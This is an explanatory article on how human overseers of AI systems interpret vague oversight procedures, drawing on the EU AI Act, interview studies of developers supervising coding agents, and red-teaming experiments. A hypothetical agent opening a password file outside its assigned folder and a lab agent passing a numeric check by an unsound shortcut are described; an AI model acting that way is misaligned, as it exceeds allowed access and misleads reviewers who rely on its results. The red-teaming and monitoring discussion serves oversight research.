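# How human overseers of AI systems interpret ambiguous safety procedures

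## Who oversees AI systems, and what makes a safety procedure ambiguous

Human oversight of AI means watching, testing, reviewing and sometimes stopping AI systems to limit the harm they do. An overseer is a person an organisation has assigned to do part of this work. Overseers usually follow an oversight procedure, which is a set of written instructions on what to check, when to act and whom to tell. Many of these procedures are ambiguous in the broad sense that their wording allows more than one reasonable reading or does not settle the case at hand. The overseer then has to work out what the procedure requires, sometimes within minutes and sometimes without noticing that there is a choice. Safety researchers have studied how people do this in hospitals, aircraft hangars and process plants for decades. Research on AI overseers is recent and limited, which means much of the evidence has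 to come from these older fields.

### The overseers and their instructions

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. These people monitor the system and intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. The definition does not rank those grounds, and they can conflict.

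Gaube and colleagues also argue that one layer of oversight is seldom enough. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist might correct the report on one patient, while a system designer watches for a slow loss of accuracy over many patients and retrains the model. A compliance officer, working from patients' reports, might order retraining to meet the hospital's legal and contractual duties.

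Companies that build or run general-purpose AI models tend to divide oversight among run-time monitors, on-call engineers and content reviewers. Run-time monitors watch a system while it operates, usually by checking a queue of outputs or actions that software has flagged. Their procedure typically requires them to pass each item, block it, or escalate it to someone with more authority or to an outside body such as the police. On-call engineers respond to alerts at any hour. They follow a runbook, a list of steps for a known kind of fault. They acknowledge the alert, judge its severity, contain the damage and contact the right colleague. Content reviewers compare conversations or generated material with a written policy, then choose a category and a consequence, such as a warning or a closed account.

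Red-teamers do much of their work before release, probing a system to find harmful or unsafe behaviour before others do. Their instructions specify which harms to look for, how to record an attempt and how to rate the result. Safety committees read test results, and rarely single outputs, to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the condition that triggers a required action. The thresholds often come from the company's safety framework, a published document that lists which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what safeguards each one requires.

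All these instructions use words that take judgement to apply, such as "suspicious", "severe", "harmful" or "dangerous". A drafter can try to remove the judgement by replacing a standard with a rule. A standard, such as "stop if unsafe", requires a decision in each case, while a rule, such as "stop after two alerts", sets the criterion in advance. A rule leaves less to judgement, but someone still has to decide whether two alerts from the same event count as two.

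### The wording of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by their level of risk, contains a much-discussed example of open wording. Article 14 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring or border control, that the provider developing them must meet. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can ensure a system is "effectively overseen" while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "duly monitor" the system and "correctly interpret" its output. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system in a "safe state".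 Under the text on the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the "necessary support".

The Article does not specify whether a recruiter who oversees a tool that scores job applications must check every rejection or only a sample to "duly monitor" it. If the recruiter stops the tool halfway through 4,000 applications, it is also unclear whether leaving the rest unscored is a safe state or whether the recruiter must set aside the scores already given. Nor does the Article explain what a person who "remains aware" of automation bias would do differently in practice.

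The Act mostly leaves others to answer these questions. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a legal talk from a 2025 seminar in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that the Act gives few technical specifications. The provider decides which measures are appropriate, and the deployer carries out its share according to the provider's instructions for use. Two organisations have therefore interpreted the duty before it reaches the recruiter. The overseer may be an employee who uses the system for ordinary work, or an outsider. Lauber-Rönsberg also said that the oversight duties do not cover systems intended only for "a preparatory task", and that it is unclear how to interpret that exception.

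One paragraph of Article 14 comes closer to a rule. Where a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. An inspector can check how many people verified a match, but both people again need the "necessary" competence. The requirement also does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is "disproportionate" under European or national law.

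Researchers doubt that an inspector could check the rest as easily. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle. It notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar requirements that are even less specific. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the duty on awareness hard to enforce, partly because bias also arises from design and context, which the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address.

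Even specialists read "effective" in different ways. At the 2025 seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz tied effective oversight to the overseer having enough power over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues assess it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A diligent, well-informed overseer who reverses good outputs about as often as bad ones could meet Langer and Sterz's conditions without reducing harm.

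None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which may narrow some of the open phrases. Many overseers inside AI companies will remain outside both Articles because the general-purpose models they watch are not in themselves high-risk systems.

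### Oversight and control

The meaning of "oversight" is unsettled. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how management research, regulation and AI policy use "oversight" and "control", and found that writers often treat the terms as interchangeable or define neither. The paper proposes using "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, such as a sandbox, a programmed limit, or a person who can shut the system down. "Oversight" would cover measures that work after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them, or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. Red-teaming and an anomaly detector that alerts a human both count as oversight under this definition, because neither stops a failure unless somebody then uses a control.

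By that division, Article 14 puts control under the heading of oversight, because it covers the stop button (control) as well as watching for anomalies (oversight). A monitor who understands the job as oversight will record a strange action and report it in the morning, while one who understands it as control will halt the system first and write the report later. Manheim and Homewood also describe jobs that involve neither, in which people approve a decision that the system has in effect already made, providing only "a veneer of human oversight".

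Their distinction between oversight and control is hard to maintain in places. They recognise a form of "active oversight" in which a person watches in real time and steps in, which looks a lot like control. They also concede that the label can depend on where managers draw the boundary of the system. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the line if the boundary excludes the inspector, but is a component of it if the boundary includes them. The distinction is probably most useful for asking whoever drafts a procedure whether a person is supposed to notice something or stop it. Many jobs involve some of both, and people ordinarily call all of it oversight.

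### Five kinds of ambiguity

A procedure can define all its terms and still leave people unsure what to do. *Impact of systems ambiguity on guideline compliance in intensive care units* (Gurses, Xiao and Seidl, 2011) reports interviews with 20 hospital staff about infection guidelines and groups their answers into five kinds of "systems ambiguity", defined as "uncertainty or vagueness that may prevent a work system from achieving its purpose". Because the scheme comes from intensive care, it can serve as a checklist for AI oversight but is not evidence about it.

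A company that runs AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) might give its monitors this instruction: "Review flagged agent sessions promptly and escalate serious cases to the safety lead." This instruction contains all five kinds of ambiguity.

- Task ambiguity: "review" could mean reading the flagged step, or reading the whole session to find out what led up to it.
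- Responsibility ambiguity: the alert goes to the monitor and to the on-call engineer, and each can reasonably suppose that the other has it.
- Expectation ambiguity: "promptly" could mean within ten minutes or by the end of the shift, and the monitor does not know whether the manager cares more about speed or thoroughness.
- Method ambiguity: the monitor may or may not be allowed to rely on the agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it was doing. The alternative is to go through the system logs, which takes much longer.
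- Exception ambiguity: the session turns out to belong to a red-teamer who provoked the behaviour on purpose, and the instruction has no provision for tests.

The most difficult word in the sentence, "serious", leaves the threshold for escalation unspecified and does not fit easily under any of these. Because AI procedures rely so heavily on thresholds, the hospital scheme probably needs a sixth entry before anyone uses it here.

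### One alert, four responses

An overseer who decides for themselves what an unclear procedure requires has reinterpreted it, whether or not they notice. Other departures from a procedure can look the same to an observer. Suppose a coding agent opens a file of passwords outside its assigned folder, and this triggers an alert. The procedure has two sentences: "If an agent gains unauthorised access to passwords, pause it from the console. Enter every alert in the log before closing it."

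Ruth sees that the file was open to every account in the company. She takes "unauthorised" to mean getting past a barrier, concludes that the agent got past none, logs the alert and lets the agent run. This is reinterpretation. Another reader would have taken the word to mean "outside the assigned task" and paused the agent. (Lawyers have names for two ways of choosing: textualism goes by the ordinary meaning of the words in context, purposivism by the aim behind the rule.)

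Karim thinks the procedure does require a pause. But the console can only freeze all forty agents on the server at once, and one of them is halfway through moving a customer's database. Karim instead cuts the network connection of the agent in question. This is a workaround, an informal way of getting the task done when the procedure blocks it or does not fit.

Joan's shift ends in five minutes. She closes the alert without pausing the agent or logging anything, although she knows the procedure requires a log entry. Skipping the entry is a violation, meaning a knowing departure from a clear requirement, because the procedure's second sentence is unambiguous.

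Pete is on another server, where the console can pause individual agents. He means to pause agent 41 but pauses agent 14. This is simply an error, because Pete understood the procedure and tried to follow it.

In all four cases the console shows the agent that opened the file as still running, but the cases need different remedies. Defining "unauthorised" would help only Ruth, Karim needs a better pause button, and Pete needs a display that makes it harder to confuse two numbers. An auditor who counted only the running agents would find four failures to comply and might order refresher training for everyone. The categories can also overlap. Karim knowingly skipped an explicit step in the procedure, so a strict auditor could call the workaround a violation too.

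### Two views of what a procedure is

Whether Karim deserves a reprimand or thanks depends on what one thinks procedures are for. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, contrasts two models in safety research. In the first, a procedure is the safest way to do a job, as worked out by experts. Following it takes little thought, and departures are faults that managers should correct with training and discipline. In the second, a procedure is a resource. No author can foresee every situation, so applying the text takes skill, including judging when and how to adapt it. Managers who hold this view try to find out why practice differs from the text before they press for compliance.

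Dekker's main point is that operators face a double bind. An inquiry can fault a monitor for failing to adapt if they stick to the listed triggers while an agent does something alarming that no trigger describes. It can also fault a monitor who adapts unsuccessfully, such as one who pauses a system on a hunch and needlessly takes down a hospital's appointment service.

Andrew Hale and David Borys developed the contrast further in 2013 and set out the advantages and disadvantages of each model. Fixed rules, for instance, suit novices and the few steps that nobody may ever skip. Manheim and Homewood list new situations that a procedure doesn't cover among the ways supervision fails. AI is changing fast and will produce many of them, which favours skilled adaptation. But a company that wants to release a product has reasons to prefer a lenient reading, and an overseer who is free to adapt a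 safeguard could use that freedom to remove it, which favours fixed rules.

The resource view rests on a distinction between "work as imagined", the job as procedure writers picture it, and "work as done", the job as it actually goes. Someone writing an alert procedure may picture a monitor with one alert and complete logs, when the monitor actually has sixty alerts and no permission to open the customer's files. Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, hold that the two always differ in work as complex as health care, and they tested a way to find the differences before a guideline takes effect. The method is to break a draft into its separate activities and identify what starts each one, what it produces, what must already be in place, what resources and time it needs, and what controls it.

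They applied it to two intensive-care guidelines that looked well written and ready for use. The Australian guideline listed 22 activities for managing a unit's beds as it filled up. Staff who followed it exactly could not have completed some of them, and it left out the step of releasing spare beds for planned surgery. The Danish guideline covered moving patients from intensive care to an ordinary ward. Clinicians from both departments went through it in an hour and a half and found that many of the steps required a doctor and a nurse from each side to meet at short notice, which they judged unrealistic. The exercise also showed that the draft didn't say who had the authority to set the date of the transfer.

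## Interviews and experiments with people who oversee AI

The few studies that question or observe people who oversee AI usually address other questions, such as whether oversight prevents discrimination or how to design a better screen for overseers. Four projects from 2024 to 2026 provide some evidence about how overseers interpret unclear procedures, although all four studied oversight in general and none set out to test such a procedure. Participants in each project had to decide for themselves what counted as an adequate check, and some explained how they decided.

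### When developers think they have checked enough

The most detailed account comes from software development. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Thirteen of the developers had programmed for seven years or more, and twelve used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the authors' employer, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to talk. Unlike people who monitor a queue of alerts, these developers oversee a tool they use for their own work.

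The interviewer gave no definition of oversight and let the developers explain what it meant to them. Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted the answers into four forms of work:

- A priori control means limiting the agent before it starts, for instance with a list of things it may never delete. Some developers spent a lot of time on this. One had hardly touched the default settings, and another used an agent that a different team had set up.
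- In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together and often split the job into pieces small enough to test separately.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary. Developers rarely did this, probably because they mostly gave agents small tasks. On important company software a task usually took a minute or less.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the result. Developers talked about this more than anything else.

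The paper acknowledges that the order of the list partly reflects the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run. Still, the first two forms are easy to overlook. A company that writes a procedure only for reviewing finished code leaves each developer to decide how much freedom the agent gets in the first place.

The interview guide also includes a question about how developers define "goodness" in an agent's actions and outputs. It has no question about the employer's rules for review, so the interviews can't rule out that developers had such rules, and some may well have. The interviews do record the definitions developers worked with, which vary a great deal.

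How closely developers checked an agent's code depended largely on what the code was for. One developer who worked on software with many connected parts read and approved "every single line", because colleagues in meetings would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another reviewed an agent's additions to existing software more strictly than a person's. A third was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype or a demonstration. This seems sensible, but it leaves the decision about when a prototype has become a product to a developer who wants to move on.

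Developers also invented their own warning signs. Several treated an unusually long run or conversation as a hint that the agent had lost track of the task. One engineering manager had noticed that agents began doing "random things" after 30 minutes to an hour. This is effectively a threshold based on personal experience with the tools of mid-2025, and it could become outdated with the next model without the manager noticing.

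### Four shortcuts and what they leave out

Reviewing an agent's code is slow. Developers found the code harder to read than their own, there was a lot of it, and after each correction they felt they had to go through everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts developers used to cope, each of which amounts to a working definition of adequate review.

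The first is to check the plan and assume that the agent followed it. One developer looked at the plan, objected to anything that seemed wrong, and ignored what the agent did in between. "That's what everyone does," the developer said, before conceding that there might be another way. The developer had no rule to cite, so they appealed to what they took to be common practice.

The second shortcut treats passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer had the agent run the tests and show the results, which were easier to review than the code. Another suggested that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product was supposed to do. Those conditions are hard to meet. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research on software fixes that passed their tests and were still broken. Agents also write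 some of the tests themselves, and an agent that misunderstands the task may well build the same misunderstanding into the test.

A third way to save time is to skim. One developer looked over the name and inputs of each new function before releasing code, and asked the agent whether any that seemed out of place were needed. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, then checked that the main parts were there and properly connected. The agent also made the diagram, so this check shares a weakness with the first.

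The fourth shortcut is to trust the agent in areas the developer doesn't know well, where they are least able to catch a mistake. One developer said that with a code library they had never used, they usually had to trust the model. Another gave two different agents the same task and felt more confident when the agents agreed. A third released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

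Suppose a company requires developers to review every line before release, without specifying whether "review" means reading the code or understanding it. The developer who has to explain the code in meetings and the newcomer to Go could both comply, but only the first is in a position to notice a subtle error. An auditor who checked whether they had opened each file would see no difference between them.

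Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex for anyone to check completely. They disagreed at first, because one author saw risky shortcuts where another saw ways of coping, and they settled the matter by going back to the developers' reasons for using them. But a good reason for skipping part of a check doesn't make the check better at catching mistakes. The researchers leave open which shortcuts companies should accept and which are too dangerous.

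The study doesn't include any employers' procedures, so it is also hard to say which of these shortcuts count as reinterpretation. If a procedure says only that a developer must review the agent's work, reading the plan and the test results is one interpretation of "review", but if it says to read the code, the same behaviour is a workaround or a violation. The developers in the study also worked for well-resourced firms and mostly delegated short tasks, which made review easier and monitoring almost optional. They would probably face harder choices with agents that work unattended for hours.

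### A right answer by the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes cases in which an expert rejects an output that meets the written criterion. The report, published by the technology and society research institute Data & Society, draws its case studies from one computational biology laboratory, with field notes from October to December 2025. The laboratory's team was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Passi also co-wrote the developer study, so the two works are not fully independent.

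In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have followed the laboratory's usual method of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. The agent's figures fell within the team's margin for a correct answer, so it passed. When the team checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

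Ryo (a pseudonym), the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The written criterion covered only the numbers. Treating each fly separately was a laboratory norm, which Ryo applied because the exercise was meant to test whether the agent could do acceptable science. A reviewer who went strictly by the criterion would have passed the agent and could have defended the decision.

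Ryo had also devised a quick check for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so on a graph one trace should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph can still look plausible when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen if the agent confuses programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

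The team members also had to define some of their own terms, and they were still deciding what their test was for while they were running it. They disagreed over how much of the method to include in an agent's instructions, and their supervisor asked, "What would we call cheating?" The worry was that very detailed instructions would give away the solution, so a success would reflect the writer's skill more than the agent's. But in one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with very sparse instructions.

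Passi and Singh use these cases to argue, much as Langer and Sterz do, that people need knowledge of an agent and control over it before they can step in effectively. People also need to see what the agent does, which can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They recommend that organisations decide in advance what counts as an incident and who may halt an agent, inspect its records or escalate a concern. Those decisions would address several ambiguities in a typical oversight procedure. The laboratory cases support the claim that outputs alone can mislead a reviewer, but they don't test whether the recommendations work. A team that studies agents for a living also has more time to investigate an odd result than most overseers do.

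### Checking an AI grader

The clearest case of several people interpreting the same loose instruction comes from *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), a study of interface design. It reports on workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants received two exam exercises with 41 answers each, a model solution, and the points an AI had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

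The researchers explained that university regulations required a person to check whether the AI had awarded valid points and to identify possible errors. They deliberately left the method open and asked participants to think about different approaches. Many people tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others used what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly. Some concentrated on borderline cases, to make sure those students were graded fairly, or on the tests that were easiest and most enjoyable to mark.

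These are all reasonable ways to look for errors, but they protect different people. A checker who looks only for undeserved points won't help a student whom the AI has marked too harshly. The regulation, as the researchers described it, doesn't specify which mistake matters more.

Afterwards, participants discussed what they would need to do the job well. Faas and colleagues found four main needs, including a clear understanding of the overseer's role, responsibilities and tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that overseers notice when an instruction leaves too much open, but it comes from twelve people in an artificial exercise. No comparison group received more precise instructions, so it is unknown whether clearer ones would have helped anyone find more errors.

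### Overriding AI advice without a rule

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger study. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) examined whether human oversight stops discriminatory advice from leading to discriminatory decisions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy.

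To create a pool of applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, saw it grow to 300 and chose how much to pay back. They then used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

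Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from the fair AI and a third had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI had graded each characteristic, so participants could have tried to discount the marks for gender. But the published design includes no rule on whether to do that, reject the recommendation or accept it, so participants had to work out for themselves what the warning required.

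Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Bankers with the generic AI also did worse by rejecting its advice. The applicants they picked had repaid about 110 units on average, compared with about 120 for the applicants it recommended.

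In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But "override" may be too strong a word for some of these choices. Participants without an AI did no better than chance, so many people may simply have found the task hard and paid little attention to the grades.

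The advice still had some influence. With the generic AI, participants became less likely to choose Italians. The published results on gender are less clear. Without an AI, participants somewhat favoured women. The conference paper and the summary of the full report state that the generic AI turned this into a bias against women, but a detailed results section describes only a weaker bias against men. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit at the Centre behind the study, announced that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. This is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that people usually followed the AI's advice.

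The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, and seven of them also joined group workshops. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they generally put the company first. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one banker said. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

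A few had a standard that was closer to a rule. One interviewee said staff could depart from an AI's suggestion on a loan if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and judged their credibility. Others were more willing to rely on AI for minor decisions than for important ones.

Participants asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI. They also wanted feedback on how their decisions turned out, since without it they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend guidelines on overriding, a way for users to justify their overrides, and regular monitoring of the results for bias.

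The experiment doesn't show that such guidelines would work, because the researchers didn't compare people who had them with people who didn't. The interviews suggest that people who defer to company policy would probably follow a company's guidance on overrides even if it put profit ahead of fairness. In that case, a clearer procedure would make their decisions more consistent but not fairer.

### What people say and what they do

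The Joint Research Centre's experiment also gives reason to doubt what overseers say in interviews. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how much they had relied on the AI, and found no significant relationship between their answers and whether they had followed its recommendations. Participants with the fair AI also rated it no fairer than others rated the generic one, although the researchers had told everyone which kind they had. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to people's wish to give answers that made them look good.

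The same problem could affect the developer interviews. A developer's claim to read every line is good evidence of what they think a responsible reviewer should do, but weaker evidence of what they do when they are tired. Interviews are still the best way to learn about people's reasons and private rules. An activity log wouldn't show that a manager distrusts an agent after half an hour, or that a developer skims because they believe everyone else does. But a sample of 17 people, most of them from one company, is too small and narrow to establish how common a shortcut is. Developers also can't report errors they failed to notice.

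Neither Dhanorkar and colleagues nor Passi and Singh measured how often people approve an agent's request without checking it. A company that runs coding agents could estimate this from its records of how long each approval took and whether anyone opened the files first. To learn whether the quick approvals did harm, it would also have to trace later faults to the changes that caused them.

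## Experiments with the instructions given to red-teamers

The most direct way to test whether a procedure's wording matters is to give different versions of it to comparable overseers. The closest thing to this in AI oversight is an experiment on red-teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collected instructions from past exercises, turned five of them into 45 versions, and measured how often each version led to harmful output. The red-teamers were AI agents, though, so the results are only suggestive of how wording affects people.

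### Thirteen ways the instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues first reviewed 228 exercises and methods. People did the probing in 38 of them, and an AI system did in the other 190. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed dozens of practitioners for *Summon a demon and bind it* and defined the red-teaming of language models as a manual activity. By that definition, the 190 automated methods would not count as red-teaming.

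The review identifies thirteen ways in which instructions vary. Four concern the text itself: how specifically it names the risk, how long it is, whether it includes examples, and whether it defines harm. In one exercise, people were told to "make the AI behave badly" and had to decide for themselves what "harmful" meant. Other exercises provided taxonomies with criteria for each category of harm. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words.

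The other nine concern the exercise around the text:

- the expertise participants need
- the kind of system they test and how they reach it
- what they may and may not do
- whether they only probe the system or also judge the results
- how someone decides that an attempt has succeeded
- the format for reports
- limits on time and on the number of attempts
- whether participants work at the same time
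- what they get for taking part

Exercises with human participants lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Participants in one received $38 for a brief session, and those in another received $2,000 for ten hours of expert work.

A single document can mix rules with standards. The security company Gray Swan told professional testers not to delete data, which is close to a rule. It also told them to pause and ask permission if an action was "more likely to cause harm than provide value". Whether to ask depends entirely on the tester's own estimate, so a tester who is sure that an action is worthwhile will not ask.

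Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may therefore give almost entirely different instructions, which makes their results hard to compare. The review probably understates how much guidance people received, because it relies on public reports. Some organisations withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing any instructions. Organisers of in-person events may also have answered questions on the spot, and those answers rarely appear in a report.

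### 45 instructions and 22,500 attacks

For the simulation, Feffer and colleagues took five instruction documents that Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the Korean university KAIST and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each document into nine versions, one for each combination of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, to their bodies or property, and to their mental health) and three levels of detail. This produced 45 instruction sets. For autonomy, the low-detail instructions named only the broad kind of harm. The medium-detail instructions named a narrower one, the loss of intellectual property, and the high-detail instructions added the specific case of getting a model to reproduce a long passage from a particular novel.

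The same AI agent then wrote 100 attacks under each instruction set, and the researchers ran them against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a valid result. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success.

| Feature of the instruction | Version | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the risk | Low | 0.183 |
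| | Medium | 0.161 |
| | High | 0.173 |
| Length | Short | 0.180 |
| | Medium | 0.149 |
| | Long | 0.192 |
| Examples | Included | 0.217 |
| | Not included | 0.144 |
| Definition of harm | Included | 0.151 |
| | Not included | 0.187 |

All four features made a statistically significant difference, but the results don't lead to simple advice. The partial recovery in the success rate at high specificity came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, the rate fell each time the instruction became more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a specific harm focuses the search, which backfires if models are heavily guarded against that harm or if the narrower search leaves too little to explore.

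The results on length are also hard to explain. One interpretation in the paper is that a short instruction leaves the agent free to use what it already knows and a long one gives it plenty of material, while a medium one restricts it without giving it much to work with, but this is a guess made after seeing the results. The best length also depends on the analysis, since long instructions had the highest raw success rate but short ones did better after accounting for the other features.

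### How much the choice of risk matters

To judge the size of these effects, Feffer and colleagues compared the choice of harm with the choice of target model. In their statistical model, a typical difference between kinds of harm (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success, or the number of successes per failure, by 1.24. A typical difference between target models multiplied them by 1.31. These differences would raise a success rate of 0.17 to about 0.20 and 0.21, respectively.

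So what the agent was told to look for mattered nearly as much as which model it attacked. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise's designers largely decide what it covers. If red-teamers find few harms of some kind, that result reflects their instructions as well as the model, and an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody asked them to find.

That conclusion is sound, but the comparison of 1.24 with 1.31 is fragile because it rests on three kinds of harm and five fairly similar targets. Adding a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target increased the differences between targets so much that the 1.31 would become about 5.7. The choice of harm looks nearly as important as the choice of model only if all the models are about equally easy to attack.

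The 1.24 isn't purely an effect of wording either. Physical harm had the lowest success rate, perhaps because developers put the most effort into training models to refuse such requests. An agent instructed to target physical harm therefore faces stronger defenses, however well it understands the instruction.

### Why a lower success rate doesn't discredit a definition

The experiment doesn't support giving red-teamers examples and no definitions, though the table alone might suggest it. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but left the examples and definitions as they were in the original documents. Anthropic's had examples, Meta's had definitions, the AI Security Institute's had both, and the other two had neither. The comparison for definitions is therefore between two documents and three others, which also differ in many other ways. Meta's,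 for instance, limited each message to 30 words, which could have weakened the attacks with or without definitions.

A second run of the experiment, in which a frontier model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks, gives another reason for caution. Feffer and colleagues report that all the main findings held, but under their original method of analysis, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant. They became significant again only when the researchers stopped accounting for which of the five documents each instruction came from. The researchers justify this change by saying that examples and definitions never vary within a document, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the document itself. But for the same reason, thousands of attacks based on five documents provide only five documents' worth of evidence about definitions.

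The results also depend on a single judge, and the choice of judge can matter a great deal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models. All eight agreed on 928 responses, mostly that the attack had failed, but they split on 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had marked as successes. One evaluator rated the first model as more vulnerable and another the second, while the human labels showed little difference. The threshold for success matters too. One evaluator scored responses from 1 to 5, and counting only the top score as a success cut the attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

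Even if definitions of harm lower the success rate, they could still improve a red-teaming exercise. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot pushes customers into debts they can't repay. Without a definition, red-teamers might get it to swear and make tasteless jokes, and report a long list of successes. With one, they might report only three successes, but all would be about debt and so far more useful to the bank.

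Feffer and colleagues suggest instead that an example gives the agent a pattern to imitate, whereas a formal definition may trigger a refusal. If the refusals come from the agent's safety training, the effect might not carry over to people. The researchers acknowledge that simulations can't replace research with human participants. They also concede that some effect was almost certain from the start, because language models react even to meaningless changes in formatting.

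### What people did with open and specific instructions

The phrase "make the AI behave badly" comes from an early exercise at Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on several models. The instructions suggested a few topics and encouraged creativity, but the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. After each turn, the crowdworkers saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

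The researchers had three reviewers rate 1,000 of these conversations on the same scale. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Among the three reviewers and the original red-teamer, it was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer. Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair agreement". Some of the disagreement was about degree, since it shrank when ratings of 3 and 4 counted as the same answer, but a good deal remained over whether the attack had worked at all.

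The exercise can't show whether the missing definition was to blame, because every participant had the same open instruction. Ganguli and colleagues noticed afterwards that nobody had tried to get the models to write harmful computer code, a possibility they could have mentioned in the instructions. They had chosen to say less so as not to limit people's creativity, and they admitted that they didn't know how prescriptive to be.

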